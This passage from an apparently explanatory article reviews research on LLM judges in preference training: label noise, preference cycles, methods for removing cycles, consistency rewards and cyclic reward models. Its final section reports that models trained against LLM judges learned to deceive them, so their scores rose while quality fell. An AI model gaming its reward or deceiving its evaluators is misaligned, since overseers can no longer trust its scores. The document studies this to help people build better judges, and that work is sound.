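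Leaderboards compare answers from different models, but in training one model often writes all the candidates, and they may differ very little. Gao and colleagues, for example, sampled eight answers to each prompt from one model and grouped them at random into four pairs. Sage's hard set has a similar design, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's 25% flip rate on that set is a better guide to its reliability as a labeller than its 7% rate on the easy set.

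How a developer pairs answers also determines whether cycles can occur. When each answer belongs to only one pair, as in Gao and colleagues' design, cycles are impossible, and an inconsistent judge produces some wrong labels instead. In a GRPO group with pairwise judging, the judge compares every answer with every other, so cycles are possible.

Pan and colleagues point out that a model in reinforcement learning gradually produces answers less like those its reward model was trained on. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and small changes in wording can alter its scores considerably.

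### What random errors did to trained models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and used the result to train a much smaller T5 model with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The same reward model judged how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before preference training.

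When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but training on purely random labels made the model worse.

A rough calculation suggests why the damage accelerates. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips at random, the number needed to tell which of two closely matched answers is better grows in proportion to

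$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

A flip rate of 15% doubles the number, a rate of 30% multiplies it by about six, 40% by 25, and 45% by 100.

Gao and colleagues also collected published estimates of how often labels disagree with a reference. Labels from AI models disagreed 22% of the time on the Reddit summaries and 28% to 30% of the time on a dialogue dataset. Labels from human crowd workers on MT-Bench disagreed 19% to 37% of the time. Most of these rates are in the range where extra random errors did fairly little damage.

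Which pairs the judge got wrong didn't seem to matter much. One simulated judge flipped the verdict on every pair with the same probability, while another made most of its mistakes on close pairs. At equal noise rates, the trained models did about equally well. This is some evidence against the idea that flips between close texts are harmless, but a single model wrote all the answers, so few pairs may have differed much in quality.

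The study is from 2024 and its models are small. More importantly, its simulated judges had no shared bias, such as a preference for longer text, so it measured the harm from random error but not from systematic error, which the arithmetic suggests is worse.

### Removing cycles from the reward

*Voting with the Graph* tests whether cycles harm a trained model. GPT-5.2's verdicts contained a cycle in 5.0% of sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, and DeepSeek-V3.2's did in 8.2%. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets, since only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes fit a ranking.

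The method looks for a ranking that conflicts with few verdicts, drops the conflicting ones, and sets each answer's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so counting wins leaves two ties. The ranking A, B, C, D conflicts only with D's win over A. Dropping that verdict gives the four answers rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, respectively.

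The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 real user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table shows Arena-Hard scores, graded by GPT-4.1. Each score is the average of five runs, with a standard deviation of about one point.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Separate score for each answer | 48.4 |
| Win rate, all verdicts | 51.6 |
| Win rate, verdicts dropped at random | 51.6 |
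| Win rate, conflicting verdicts reversed | 51.0 |
| Conflicting verdicts dropped | 52.9 |

Dropping the conflicting verdicts gained 1.3 points over using all of them (standard error about 0.7), so this result alone could be chance. But the method was also ahead under each of four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, which makes a small real gain likely. Switching from separate scores to comparisons produced a larger gain of 3.2 points, although separate scores did better than the plain win rate on MT-Bench.

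Accuracy alone may be a poor basis for choosing a judge. Of the four prompts, the most accurate was right on 85.7% of the benchmark pairs where it named a winner, and the least accurate on 76.8%. With the plain win rate as reward, the least accurate prompt produced a slightly better model, scoring 51.6 compared with 50.6. That prompt called more ties, which left fewer verdicts to form cycles. The difference between the models is small enough to be chance, but the more accurate prompt had no visible benefit.

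### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

Developers can also clean the data used to train a judge. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models to the AlpacaEval questions, judging each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, they recorded a tie. For each question, they then looked for groups of answers in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any answer to any other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and kept only the verdicts that agreed with the ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

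Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and on the cleaned data, and tested both versions on answers from seven other models. The share of answers in an inconsistent group was 64.3% with the full data and 50.5% with the cleaned data. Deleting a random fifth of the data had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts were removed, not just on how many.

These percentages are not cycle rates, because they also count chains of ties, which can be sensible. Besides removing cycles, the filter dropped at least one verdict whenever a pair's winner changed with the order, since the two verdicts contradicted each other. Training on the cleaned data may therefore have reduced position bias, and the experiment doesn't separate that from any effect on cycles.

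Agreement with human choices rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions. Yu and colleagues didn't train a model on the cleaned judge's verdicts, so any benefit from doing so is an inference.

This kind of filtering may discard the most useful pairs. Yu and colleagues suggest that inconsistent preferences arise when two answers are nearly equal or when each is better on a different criterion, and those are the pairs on which a judge most needs training. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one verdict gives about a score gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first text wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a 90–10 pair, so a verdict on the even pair gives almost three times as much information.

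The objection is weaker if the verdict depended on the order, because it then carries little information about the texts. There is also an alternative to deletion. If $q$ is the judge's average preference for A over both orders, a developer can train on

$$-q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

Training on a pair with $q = 0.5$ then teaches the reward model to give the two answers similar scores, whereas deleting the pair teaches it nothing about them. But if the judge is strongly biased, $q$ will be close to 0.5 even when one answer is clearly better, and the reward model will wrongly learn to score them similarly.

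### Rewarding a judge for consistent verdicts

Another approach is to make the judge itself more consistent. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before judging, using reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better one was known. For ordinary chat prompts, they produced the worse answer by having a model respond to a distorted version of the question. For mathematics, they used an answer with the wrong result as the worse one.

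They compared four ways of training a judge. The first judge saw each pair of answers in a single random order. The second saw both orders and received a reward for each correct verdict, while the third received a reward only if it was right in both orders. The fourth learned to score each answer separately. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers.

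| Judge (8 billion parameters) | Right in both orders | Flips, or ties for separate scores | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Single order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, joint reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| Separate scores | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |

The joint reward reduced flips by eight points but didn't improve accuracy in a single order, which averaged 58.8% with separate rewards and 58.3% with the joint reward. Some former flips became correct in both orders and others became wrong in both, which is why the last column rises. Someone who labels data in both orders and discards conflicts would get more labels with the joint reward, but about 62% of the labels are correct with either reward.

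Separate scoring looks much better in the first column mainly because it rarely ties. If a coin toss settled its ties, it would be right on 58.5% of the pairs, the same as the others. On JudgeBench, it would lead the joint reward by about three points, but that test has only 350 pairs.

This matters for training because a consistent error is harder to average out than a flip. Whitehouse and colleagues measured only the judges and did not train a language model on their verdicts, so it is unknown whether the joint reward would lead to a better model. *FairJudge* also rewards stable judgments in the last stage of training its judge.

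### Preference models that allow cycles

If some cycles reflect real preferences, a developer may want to keep them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose:

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

The first term is the usual difference between two scores. In the second term, each answer has a vector $v$ of length 1, and the matrix $W$ makes the term change sign when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. With two-dimensional vectors, the answers are points on a circle, and the second term is a constant $c$ times the sine of the angle from one to the other. If A, B and C have equal scores and are at 0°, 120° and 240°, each leads the next by $0.87c$. Setting $c$ to 0.98 gives the 70% cycle that a single score per answer can't represent.

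Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench 2, their model, which allows cycles, averaged 57.6% with Gemma-2B, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best earlier model that allows cycles. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for both alternatives. The gain with Llama is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because removing parts of a larger version of the model sometimes raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The term added to capture cycles also picked up some of the ordinary ranking, so the model separates the two imperfectly.

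Training a language model on such preferences requires a different goal, because a cycle has no best answer. Huang and colleagues train the model against its own answers, aiming for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, the model would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

With Gemma-2B as the preference model, the full method reached 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry scores and a standard version of the training. But the full method also changes its weights from round to round, giving the ordinary scores a weight of $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic term a weight of $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. The cyclic term therefore has no weight in round one and a weight of only 0.42 in round three, the last in the comparison, compared with 1.58 for the ordinary scores. The language model improved, but the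 result is weak evidence that learning from cycles was the reason.

### When the judge's score stops tracking quality

The clearest measured harm occurs when judges supply the reward for tasks without checkable answers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of various sizes to match scores from gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as ground truth. They then used those judges to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps and graded the results with gpt-oss-120b.

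Almost every model eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from the judge used to train it. The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before training (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and how gpt-oss-120b rated the models they trained.

| Judge | Agreement | Score from gpt-oss-120b by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
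| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose |

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while quality falls. Larger judges without reasoning delayed it but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either. Agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted the results of training. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point, but the models trained with them had opposite results. Similarly, in a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, the judge without reasoning matched gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs and still led to severe reward hacking, while the one with reasoning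 matched it on 94.8% and led to high scores.

Liu and colleagues found that the models had learned to deceive the judges, so high scores did not mean good answers. A judge trained to copy another's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, which would explain why answers that fooled the small judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

Systematic errors fit these results better than inconsistency does. A model can't learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to trigger an error that occurs every time it writes in a certain way. A judge that is right about 90% of ordinary answers may still make many such errors on answers it has never seen. Liu and colleagues didn't report how often their judges flipped or produced cycles, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a more consistent judge would have been harder to exploit. Testing that would require training copies of the same model with two judges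 that are equally accurate but flip at different rates.
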